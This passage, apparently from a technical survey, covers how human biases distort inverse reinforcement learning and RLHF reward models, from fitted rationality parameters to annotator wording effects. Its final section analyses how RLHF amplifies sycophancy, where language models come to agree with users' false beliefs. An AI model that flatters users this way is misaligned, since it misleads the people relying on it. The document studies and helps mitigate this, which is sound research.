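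Other researchers are adding to the biases that a planner can include. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate from a person's actions which objects she tends to overlook. They applied the method to driving scenes recorded on real roads, but the drivers whose attention they inferred were trained agents rather than people.

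### Fitting the rationality parameter

A developer who doesn't know the type of bias can still measure how unreliable a person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, keep the Boltzmann model but fit β separately for each type of feedback. They first tell the person what the reward is, for example how many points each colour of tile earns, and ask for demonstrations or comparisons that follow it. This leaves β as the only unknown, and they choose the value that makes the person's responses most probable. They then use this β to infer rewards they don't know.

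Fitting β reduces the weight the algorithm gives to a biased person's choices, but it doesn't correct the bias. Suppose we tell the woman at the fork that the rewards are 3 and 10. If the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.95, she appears to pick the worse branch more than half the time, so the best-fitting nonnegative β is zero. The algorithm then ignores her choices at forks like this one. It no longer infers that the far reward is small, but it learns nothing about that reward.

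When biased people still get much of the plan right, a model with a low β keeps some of the information their choices carry about the reward. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people crossing a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles and compared three algorithms: one with a default β of 1, one with the fitted β, and an "oracle" that was given the exact bias. They measured regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to the best possible behaviour and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. When the simulated people were short-sighted and also judged routes by their peak reward, the average regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle. Fitting this one number closed most of the gap between the default and the oracle without using any information about the biases, although each average is uncertain by about 0.1.

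For optimistic people, however, the fitted β did no better than the default. The best β varied with the reward, so a value measured on known rewards didn't carry over to unknown ones. When the optimism was extreme, no combination of reward and β could reproduce the behaviour well. The Boltzmann model closely fitted the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people, but it fitted nearly as well under every candidate reward, so a good fit was little evidence of which reward was true.

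Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone makes a mistake and picks an option that is worse by 2. If the algorithm assumes β = 0.5, the mistake makes the opposite preference 2.7 times as likely as the true one. If it assumes β = 5, the factor is about 22,000, and one mistake can outweigh a lot of good evidence. If the person makes no mistakes, though, her true reward remains among the best explanations of her behaviour whatever β the algorithm assumes.

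*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent test with the same result. The test paired four real levels of demonstrator rationality with four assumed levels in small grids. With few demonstrations, inference was best when the assumed level was lower than the real one.

In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, underestimating β still made the inferred reward values less accurate, even though the resulting behaviour was about as good. It can also lead an algorithm to request the wrong type of feedback. In one test, the simulated people were unreliable demonstrators (β = 0.1) but very good at comparisons (β = 10). An algorithm that assumed β = 1 for both had no basis for preferring comparisons.

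The best type of feedback can depend on how reliable a person is, even when she is equally reliable at every type. Demonstrations revealed more when β was high, because the person had rejected a huge number of alternatives. Comparisons revealed more when β was low, because a careless demonstrator can take any of many routes that reveal little about her reward, while a comparison can be limited to two options that distinguish between the candidate rewards.

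A bias can also affect one type of feedback but not another. A person who underestimates the chance of slipping into lava gives misleading demonstrations. When she compares recordings of two finished attempts, she can see who slipped, so her belief about the odds doesn't matter. It would matter if she were comparing two proposed routes. Ghosal and colleagues make this argument but don't test it. Their experiments with biased comparisons covered only short-sightedness, which can affect comparisons too if people pay less attention to the later part of a recording. Fitting β helped there too, but even the oracle recovered the reward well only over a narrow range of discount factors.

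They also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known rewards. The researchers treated each reward in turn as unknown and fitted β on the other four. They deliberately made demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps a second and having players keep sliding when they pressed nothing. The fitted β gave better results than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was clearest when the algorithm could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no detectable difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. However, the sample was small, and most of the errors probably came from the awkward controls. Such errors may resemble random noise more than errors caused by a deep-seated bias do.

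A single β also assumes that a person is equally careful about everything she values. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own β. Its simulated demonstrators have a β of 50 or 80 for the features they are trying to control and 0 for those they ignore. The method records how much each feature varies across their demonstrations when they attend to it and when they ignore it. Someone moving a cup might keep it level every time but vary its distance from a laptop, either because she forgot about the laptop or because she doesn't care about it. For language models, Horter and colleagues vary β from one comparison to the next.

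### Learning the planner from data

If nobody can name the bias and a fitted β is too crude, the remaining option is to learn how the person plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) models the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward and outputs the probability of each action. Because it is differentiable, gradient descent can fit its output to the demonstrations by adjusting the planner while the reward is fixed, or the reward while the planner is fixed.

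Armstrong and Mindermann's argument rules out learning both without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume throughout that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This still doesn't distinguish a reward from its negative, so they tried two additions:

- **Known rewards.** The network learns the planner from 7,000 tasks whose rewards are known, then infers the rewards of another 1,000.
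- **Near-optimal behaviour.** The network first learns to plan like a simulated optimal agent. Training then adjusts the planner and the rewards to fit the biased demonstrations.

The second version needed the initial training on an optimal agent. Without it, the inferred rewards earned an average of at most about 3% of the maximum, and sometimes a negative amount.

The tests used randomly generated grids and twelve simulated demonstrators, half of them noisy. The researchers inferred a reward, planned optimally for it, and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. For comparison, they used the same network with a fixed assumption that the demonstrator was optimal or followed the Boltzmann model, and an exact planner that assumed optimality. These are some of the results, in percent:

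| Demonstrator | Network, assumed optimal | Network, assumed Boltzmann | Network, learned from known rewards | Exact planner, assumed optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Noisy only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Noisy, gives in to nearby temptations | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
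| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner was the safest choice when the type of demonstrator was unknown. The version that relied on near-optimal behaviour also did better than either fixed assumption, averaging 85% to 86%. The gain was largest for noisy demonstrators who gave in to temptation, for whom neither fixed assumption was close.

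Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the approximation error dwarfs the benefit of learning. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1%, while the two learning methods earned 86.9% and 86.2%. The exact planner also beat the method trained on known rewards for every biased demonstrator without noise, even though it wrongly assumed the demonstrator was optimal. "Dwarfs" seems too strong for the averages, since learning gained about 10 points over the Boltzmann assumption and the approximation lost about 11. With a noisy demonstrator, the exact planner could earn as little as 8.7%. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have avoided this, which would support their suggestion to combine learned corrections with known human biases.

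On this measure, an agent can also score well by going to the best square and staying there, even if the rest of the inferred reward is wrong. A demonstrator who ends up on that square reveals its location, however badly she planned the route.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards without learning an approximate planner or running one backwards. It trains one network to summarise a set of demonstrations and another to predict the reward of any state from that summary. The method came close to the maximum possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, and it inferred rewards for simulated robot arms from demonstrations of arbitrarily poor quality. This suggests that the obstacle in 2019 was the planning network, not the general idea.

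The new method still needs examples of behaviour paired with true rewards, and the people it later observes must behave the same way as those in the examples. With enough data and a suitable network, it makes the best possible prediction of the reward from the behaviour. But if two rewards lead to the same behaviour, it can only predict a compromise between them.

It is also unclear how researchers would find out people's true rewards. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who collect people's behaviour along with their rewards must first work out those rewards, and a mistake about people's biases at that stage would go unnoticed. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people a reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did with coloured tiles. But someone earning points in a game may plan differently from someone pursuing her own goals, and Shah and colleagues expect people to have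 different biases on different tasks.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When several people demonstrate the same task, the differences between them provide information that doesn't require a known reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduce a method called IRLEED that gives each person *i* two parameters of her own. She acts on a distorted version of the shared reward,

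$$r_i(s, a) = (\theta + \varepsilon_i)^\top f(s, a)$$

where *f* lists the features of a situation, θ holds their true weights and $\varepsilon_i$ is her personal error about those weights. She then chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule with her own $\beta_i$. Someone with a large $\varepsilon_i$ consistently aims at the wrong thing, while someone with a low $\beta_i$ aims at the right thing but often misses.

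The method estimates the shared reward θ, each person's personal error and her reliability $\beta_i$ together by maximum likelihood. For each person, it compares the features in her demonstrations with those the current model predicts. It uses the difference to adjust her personal error, and sums the differences across people, weighted by $\beta_i$, to adjust θ. More reliable people therefore have more influence on θ. If a person's demonstrations are worse by her own standards than the model predicts, the method lowers her $\beta_i$.

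Ordinary IRL, which treats all demonstrations as the work of one expert, can only match the average performance of the people it learns from. In Beliaev and Pedarsani's simulated grids, IRLEED performed 30.3% better on average. The gain was largest when the demonstrators acted precisely on the wrong reward, for which a β for each person would not have been enough. In the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, when the demonstrators were both imprecise and mistaken, IRLEED learned a policy that scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator. A standard method without the personal terms scored 0.68 times as much. With good demonstrators, the two methods performed about equally well.

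The test with human data doesn't clearly show that IRLEED can handle human planning errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of skilled people playing two Atari games with demonstrations from a trained agent. On the combined data, IRLEED scored 17% higher than the standard method and 41% higher than an earlier method that modelled only skill. But the human recordings had different colours and timing from the simulated games, and all the methods did poorly when they had only the human recordings. IRLEED may mainly have learned to cope with this mismatch. On a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED did worse with a mixture of good and bad demonstrations than with the good ones alone.

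The method also cannot distinguish a shared error from a shared preference. Adding the same amount to θ and subtracting it from everyone's $\varepsilon_i$ leaves all the predicted behaviour unchanged. IRLEED's practical version chooses among these equivalent solutions by penalising large personal errors, which tends to put θ near the average of the weights people act on. Suppose the true weight on speed is 4 and three equally reliable people act on weights of 5, 4 and 3, so that the average is correct. If all three undervalue speed by a further 2, they act on 3, 2 and 1, and the estimate falls to 2. In the grid experiments, the simulated errors averaged zero across people by design, so they tended to cancel. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they cannot guarantee recovery of the true reward, and outside the grids they measured only how well the resulting policy performed.

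### A rule for choosing

Before choosing a model, the developer should ask the demonstrators to do a few tasks with an assigned reward, use each candidate model to infer that reward from the demonstrations alone, and compare the results with the reward they were assigned. The comparison should include a baseline that makes no inference, since a wrong model can do worse than that.

If people's errors on these tasks follow a recognisable pattern, such as repeatedly taking the nearer reward, the developer should build that bias into the planner, even with only a rough estimate of its strength. If there is no clear pattern, it is better to fit β separately for each type of feedback and err on the low side. A β that changes a lot from one assigned reward to the next suggests that the Boltzmann model doesn't fit. If the likely cause is a false belief about how actions affect the world, comparisons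 of finished attempts are safer than demonstrations.

Learning the whole mapping from behaviour to reward makes sense only when the developer has many known rewards from tasks and people like those the system will meet later. Personal error terms are worth adding when the data record who gave each demonstration and there is reason to think people's biases differ. This record comes automatically when each client holds its own demonstrations. If everyone is likely to share a bias, the developer has to model it directly.

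## Collecting comparisons so that less bias enters

People who compare two finished attempts don't have to plan anything, so comparisons avoid many of the errors that affect demonstrations. But their choices still depend on how much time they have, what they can check, how the responses are worded, what question they are answering and what they believe about the system. Developers control most of these conditions and can change them before training a reward model.

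### What annotators do

Annotators usually read a prompt with two or more responses and pick the better one. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, following guidelines on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, according to the course slides *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and misjudging one response can corrupt the eight pairs that include it. Popular applications also ask their users to choose between answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a ChatGPT example in which the two answers are so similar that the choice is bound to be noisy. Users may also reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, but this is a conjecture.

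Annotators usually work fast. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers £0.30 to rate a pair of responses and £0.60 to check a pair for errors. Median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies less than 90 seconds for rating and less than three minutes for checking. In that time, a checker had to read the prompt and both responses, look for up to ten types of error, and verify facts with Google or Wikipedia.

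One group checked 900 responses in this way, and another group rated their overall quality. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Getting facts wrong, or misrepresenting the text in the prompt, lowered it much less. Checkers also agreed with each other more about refusals than about facts, probably because refusals are easier to spot.

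Inattention doesn't explain these results. To test attention, the researchers sometimes included a response to a different prompt, and annotators rated it below the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these responses as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Once people decide that a response is bad, they seem to find other faults in it.

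### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers checked the responses for errors, and the researchers checked about 60 in each style themselves. These are the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
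| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in twice as many assertive responses as cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found errors in a third as many. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, which may be why they contained fewer errors. With so few responses per style, the 24.6% figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, but the fall in the crowdworkers' figures doesn't depend on the researchers' checks. The responses came from 2023 models, so the size of the effect may differ today.

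More time for fact-checking might not solve the problem. Crowdworkers reported repetition in 1.2% of assertive responses, while the researchers reported it in 10.5%, even though noticing repetition requires no outside knowledge. Complex language, however, made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

Assertive responses also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be partly because good responses sound more assertive, but a reward model trained on such ratings could still learn to reward confidence for its own sake.

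The medium can affect judgements too. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) compared ratings of responses presented as text and as audio. Listeners were less biased towards long responses, but their judgements agreed with readers' judgements about as often as expected by chance. These results do not yet show that listening gives better labels.

A checklist can draw attention to errors that annotators would otherwise overlook. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall ratings were more closely related to almost all of the listed errors when people had checked for those errors than when they had not. But whoever writes the checklist influences what counts as a good response.

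### Matching the question to the algorithm

Even a careful annotator can judge clips by a different standard from the one the algorithm assumes. Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination, where it earns 50 points. It loses 1 point per move, or 2 on brick, and the first three moves of the best route are on brick. In clip A, the van crosses the brick and loses 6 points. In clip B, it drives three moves the wrong way on ordinary road and loses 3 points.

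Someone who adds up the points in each clip prefers B. Someone who judges the driving prefers A, because that van can still finish with 41 points and the other with at most 35. Researchers call the first quantity partial return and base the second judgement on regret:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \bigl[\text{points in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\bigr]$$

Here $V^*$ is the best score still available from a position. Clip A has a regret of 41 − (−6 + 47) = 0, and clip B has a regret of 41 − (−3 + 38) = 6. If an annotator chooses A and the algorithm assumes that she added up the points, it will infer that driving on brick loses fewer points than driving on ordinary road.

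The previous section's approach would be to find a better model of the annotator. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to make annotators behave more like the model. They taught people the point values in a delivery game like this one, so they knew the true reward, and tested three interventions:

- **Displaying the numbers.** The screen showed each clip's points or its regret. This requires knowing the reward already, so it only tests whether people can be influenced.
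- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. Some then judged clips from a new game with different point values.
- **Rewording the question.** "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers measured whether people's choices moved closer to the intended rule, and whether a reward learned from those choices led to near-optimal play more often.

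| Intervention | Intended rule | People (treated/control) | Choices closer to the rule? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Points | 39/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Numbers displayed | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same game | Points | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Points | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
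| Training, new game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Points | 9/9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The one worse reward shows that following the rule isn't always enough. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has more points, but it can change whether finishing the task is worthwhile. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor result to ambiguities of this kind. Regret training may have failed to transfer to a new game because of fatigue, since participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained to count points.

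Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the points the van earned in the clip and where it ended up. The only significant shift was towards judging the van's decisions instead.

These results come from small groups of people who understood the game. The researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants from the question experiment and 19 of 49 from the first training experiment, mostly from two of its three groups. Their significance tests also treated each choice as a separate observation, although each person made about 50, so the p-values are probably too low.

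### What annotators believe about the system

Regret assumes that the system will act perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that annotators instead imagine how this particular system would act. In their model, the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Bigl(\beta \sum_t \gamma^t \bigl[A_{\text{belief}}(s^1_t, a^1_t) - A_{\text{belief}}(s^2_t, a^2_t)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

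where $A_{\text{belief}}$ is how much better an action is than the imagined system's average behaviour in that situation.

The main example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the inland road is worth 6 and falling off the cliff is worth −100. An annotator who believes the car falls 1% of the time values the cliff road at 8.9 and prefers it. If the car really falls 10% of the time, the cliff road is worth −1, and training on her preference teaches the car to take a road it can't drive safely.

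The ideal belief is therefore the one whose labels produce the best system after training. This may not be a belief in perfect behaviour, because limited data, a weak model or unreliable hardware can prevent the system from reaching it. If an annotator misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the loss in the trained system's expected return is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

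A misjudgement of δ can only reverse a choice between actions whose values differ by less than δ, so it loses at most δ in value each time the situation arises. With discounting, the situation can count at most 1/(1 − γ) times, so the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10 for δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95. The theorem assumes single-step clips, no random errors in the labels, and a system that learns each situation separately and fits every preference. The bound doesn't apply to a neural network, because it can carry an error over to other situations.

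Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with simulated annotators in a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs. The system made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the annotator could be wrong about that share. The table gives the average return after training:

| Share of random moves the annotator assumes | True share 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
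| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. Underrating a system could reduce the return more than overrating one, although the researchers emphasise the danger of overrating. Assuming that a faultless system made 10% of its moves at random reduced its return by 4.4, while assuming that the worst system was faultless reduced its return by 1.1.

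They then tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. Before judging pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it crash, and some watched nothing. Both videos in each pair showed legal driving, but one car was faster and the other more cautious. After excluding inattentive participants, they analysed 46 people per group, counting only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

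Participants' written comments suggest that the crash lowered their opinion of the car, although it might only have made them think about danger in general. The researchers didn't train a system on these labels, so the study doesn't show that better-informed annotators produce a better system.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about the system's known limitations and showing them recordings of its current behaviour, updated as training proceeds. The recordings should be a representative sample, because a developer could manipulate annotators by hiding failures. Even a representative sample from early in training might lead annotators to underestimate the system's later abilities.

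### Treating annotation as a survey

Survey researchers have studied for decades how questions shape answers, but Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that few machine learning researchers have training in data collection. Question design matters even when people answer carefully because, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question, especially when it concerns values.

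In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) apply survey standards to RLHF, focusing on how developers select and instruct annotators. They find that current practice falls short in four areas: establishing that a question measures the quality developers care about, defining whose views the annotators represent, justifying how the answers are combined, and interpreting the result accordingly. Developers need to define whose views are represented because groups can disagree. They also compare RLHF to content moderation, since the instructions given to annotators help determine what a system may say. After critically reading OpenAI's public documents since 2017, they conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate these choices. Their argument supports greater transparency, but they don't measure how much a better survey would improve a reward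 model.

Eckman (2025) recommends recruiting many diverse annotators, paying them adequately, writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level, testing the instructions and the interface, and documenting everything.

### Whose preferences do trained annotators express?

Training annotators to fit a model could replace their preferences with the designer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the training changes only how people use their reward function to make a choice, not the function itself. The van example supports this. Someone can think that B lost fewer points and that A showed better driving without changing her mind, and both answers are informative if the algorithm interprets each according to the question she answered. A neutral question doesn't avoid the problem, because people still have to interpret it. In the experiments, people without special instructions tended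 to judge by regret, so an algorithm designed for people who count points would have misinterpreted their answers.

However, the experiments can't establish that people's own values stay the same, because the researchers assigned the point values. Participants also didn't always agree with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on regret averaged 6.3, while those trained to count points averaged 4.2. Many in the second group probably gave answers they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

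The reply is convincing for instructions about how to express a judgement, such as whether to consider what happens after the clip, but it doesn't cover instructions about what is good, such as how to weigh helpfulness against harm. D'Alonzo and colleagues observe that developers already tell annotators how to interpret good behaviour. Such instructions may be justified, but they make the reward model partly represent the developer's values, and the developer should disclose this.

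### A checklist

- Don't rely on hurried crowdworkers to find factual errors. Hosking and colleagues found that they missed most of them, especially in assertive responses. The researchers suggest trained and incentivised annotators, but this remedy is untested.
- Give the responses a similar tone before people compare them. This follows from the same experiment but is untested.
- Use attention checks to remove careless annotators, but don't treat passing them as proof of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues' annotators almost always passed and still missed errors.
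- Word the question to match what the algorithm assumes, and try it out first. Rewording improved the learned reward in a small experiment, but one question shifted choices towards the wrong rule.
- If annotators need a rule, let them practise it with feedback and keep it simple. Training changed choices in groups of ten, but the harder rule didn't carry over to a new game.
- Ask annotators whether they agree with the rule. Their answers revealed a clear difference between the two rules, though using such answers to revise the instructions is untested.
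- Show annotators a representative sample of what the system can do. A single video affected people's choices, but any benefit to a system trained on real people's labels is untested.
- Write simple instructions, and publish them along with who the annotators were and how their answers were combined. The effect on reward models is untested.

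## How an annotator's bias becomes a reward gap and then a behaviour

Even careful annotation leaves some bias in the comparisons, and training can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated belief when it is false, is a useful case because researchers can measure each stage separately. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes two steps. First, comparisons that favour agreement create a reward gap, meaning that responses that agree with the user get a higher average reward than responses that correct the user. Training against that reward then makes agreement more common.

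### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the bias in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used these features to predict which response people chose. The predictions were right for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model's.

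Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But people also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal, so a response that agrees with a false belief gains on one feature and loses on another. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and a preference of 56% to 44% corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.24.

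Newer evidence suggests that much of this preference is harmless. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

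| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had stated a correct fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't simply like flattery. But they point out that a reward model trained on a dataset full of users who are right could still learn that agreement is good in general. They didn't test this by training reward models on the data.

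### From comparisons to a reward gap

Suppose a user states a false belief, and some of the possible responses agree with it while others correct it. A mixed pair contains one response of each kind. Shapira and colleagues summarise the annotators' bias on this prompt by the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed pairs}}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing response wins})}{P(\text{correcting response wins})}\right]$$

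The average is over responses that the model would write before preference training, so common responses count for more.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for each pair equal the agreeing response's reward minus the correcting response's reward. Averaging over mixed pairs gives the reward gap, which is the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction. If *B* is positive, so is the gap. This assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit every preference.

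This bias works like the raters' bias towards answer B in the first section, except that it favours whatever the user believes. So balancing the dataset between users with opposite opinions doesn't remove it.

A simpler measure would be how often agreeing responses win, but this can give the wrong sign. Suppose one correcting response faces ten agreeing ones. Nine of them win 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall. The nine mild wins have log-odds of 0.41 each and the heavy loss has log-odds of −4.60, so the average is

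$$\frac{9 \times 0.41 - 4.60}{10} \approx -0.09$$

The learned reward is therefore higher on average for correction than for agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen however often agreeing responses win, as long as they don't always win.

The result is weaker when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In one of the paper's examples, an agreeing response beats a poor correction 98% of the time, the poor correction beats a better-scoring correction 94% of the time, and the better-scoring correction beats the agreeing response 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. With these preferences and one further response, *B* is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

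Even then, a large enough *B* guarantees a positive gap:

$$\text{reward gap} \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here ε is the average error in the fitted model's win probabilities on mixed pairs, and all true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the average error is 2 percentage points and every probability is between 10% and 90%, *B* has to exceed 0.22. If some probabilities are as extreme as 1%, *B* has to exceed 2.

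### From a reward gap to a behaviour

RLHF usually trains a model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting behaviour. KL-regularised training does this by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π is the trained model's distribution over responses, π₀ is the starting model's, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are. The optimisation strength κ sets how much distance the developer accepts in return for reward. The best possible solution multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the results to sum to 1:

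$$\pi_\kappa(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\kappa r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{0}\left[e^{\kappa r}\right]$$

The subscript 0 means an average over the starting model's responses. Let *A* be 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The trained model agrees at a rate of $\mathbb{E}_0[A e^{\kappa r}]/Z$, so the change from the starting rate is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[A e^{\kappa r}]}{Z} - \mathbb{E}_0[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[A e^{\kappa r}] - \mathbb{E}_0[A]\,\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\kappa r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(A,\, e^{\kappa r})}{Z}$$

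Agreement becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, that is, when $e^{\kappa r}$ is higher on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. The same formula applies to length, formatting or any other feature a reward model favours.

Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing response has a reward of 1 and every correcting response a reward of 0. At κ = 1, training multiplies the weight on agreement by 2.72, from 0.2 to 0.54, while the weight on correction stays at 0.8. Agreement rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.8), or 40%. At κ = 2, the multiplier is 7.39, and agreement rises to 65%.

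When κ is small, the change is roughly κ × *p*(1 − *p*) × the reward gap, where *p* is the starting rate of agreement. The change is largest when the model starts out agreeing half the time, and very small when it almost never agrees with false beliefs.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If every agreeing response scores higher than every correcting one, the system returns a correction only when all N responses are corrections. With N = 4 this happens 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, so agreement rises from 20% to 59%. With N = 16 it rises to 97%. For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues derive a covariance with a power of each response's rank in place of the exponential of its reward:

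$$\text{change in agreement} = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(A,\, U^{N-1})$$

where *U* is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than this one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 1 if the order is the same.

The sign of the reward gap is guaranteed to predict the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. The table compares three sets of rewards, with agreement starting at 20% in each.

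| Rewards | Reward gap | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing responses score 1, corrections 0 | 1.00 | 40% | 65% | 59% |
| The ten agreeing responses above, against corrections scoring 0 | −0.09 | 25% | 34% | 55% |
| Agreeing responses score 1, 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 3 | 0.85 | 26% | 8% | 52% |

In the second row, the gap favours correction, but agreement falls only while κ is below about 0.1. The one terrible response greatly lowers the average reward for agreement, but it can lose only its own small probability, while the nine mildly preferred responses keep gaining probability. Counting wins would have given a better prediction here than the gap.

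The third row has the same form as a counterexample in the paper. Agreement has the higher average reward, but a few excellent corrections score higher still, and strong optimisation selects them. To predict behaviour at a particular κ, a developer should therefore compare the averages of $e^{\kappa r}$ as well as the average rewards.

### How the mechanism does in tests

To measure reward gaps, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct the user. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

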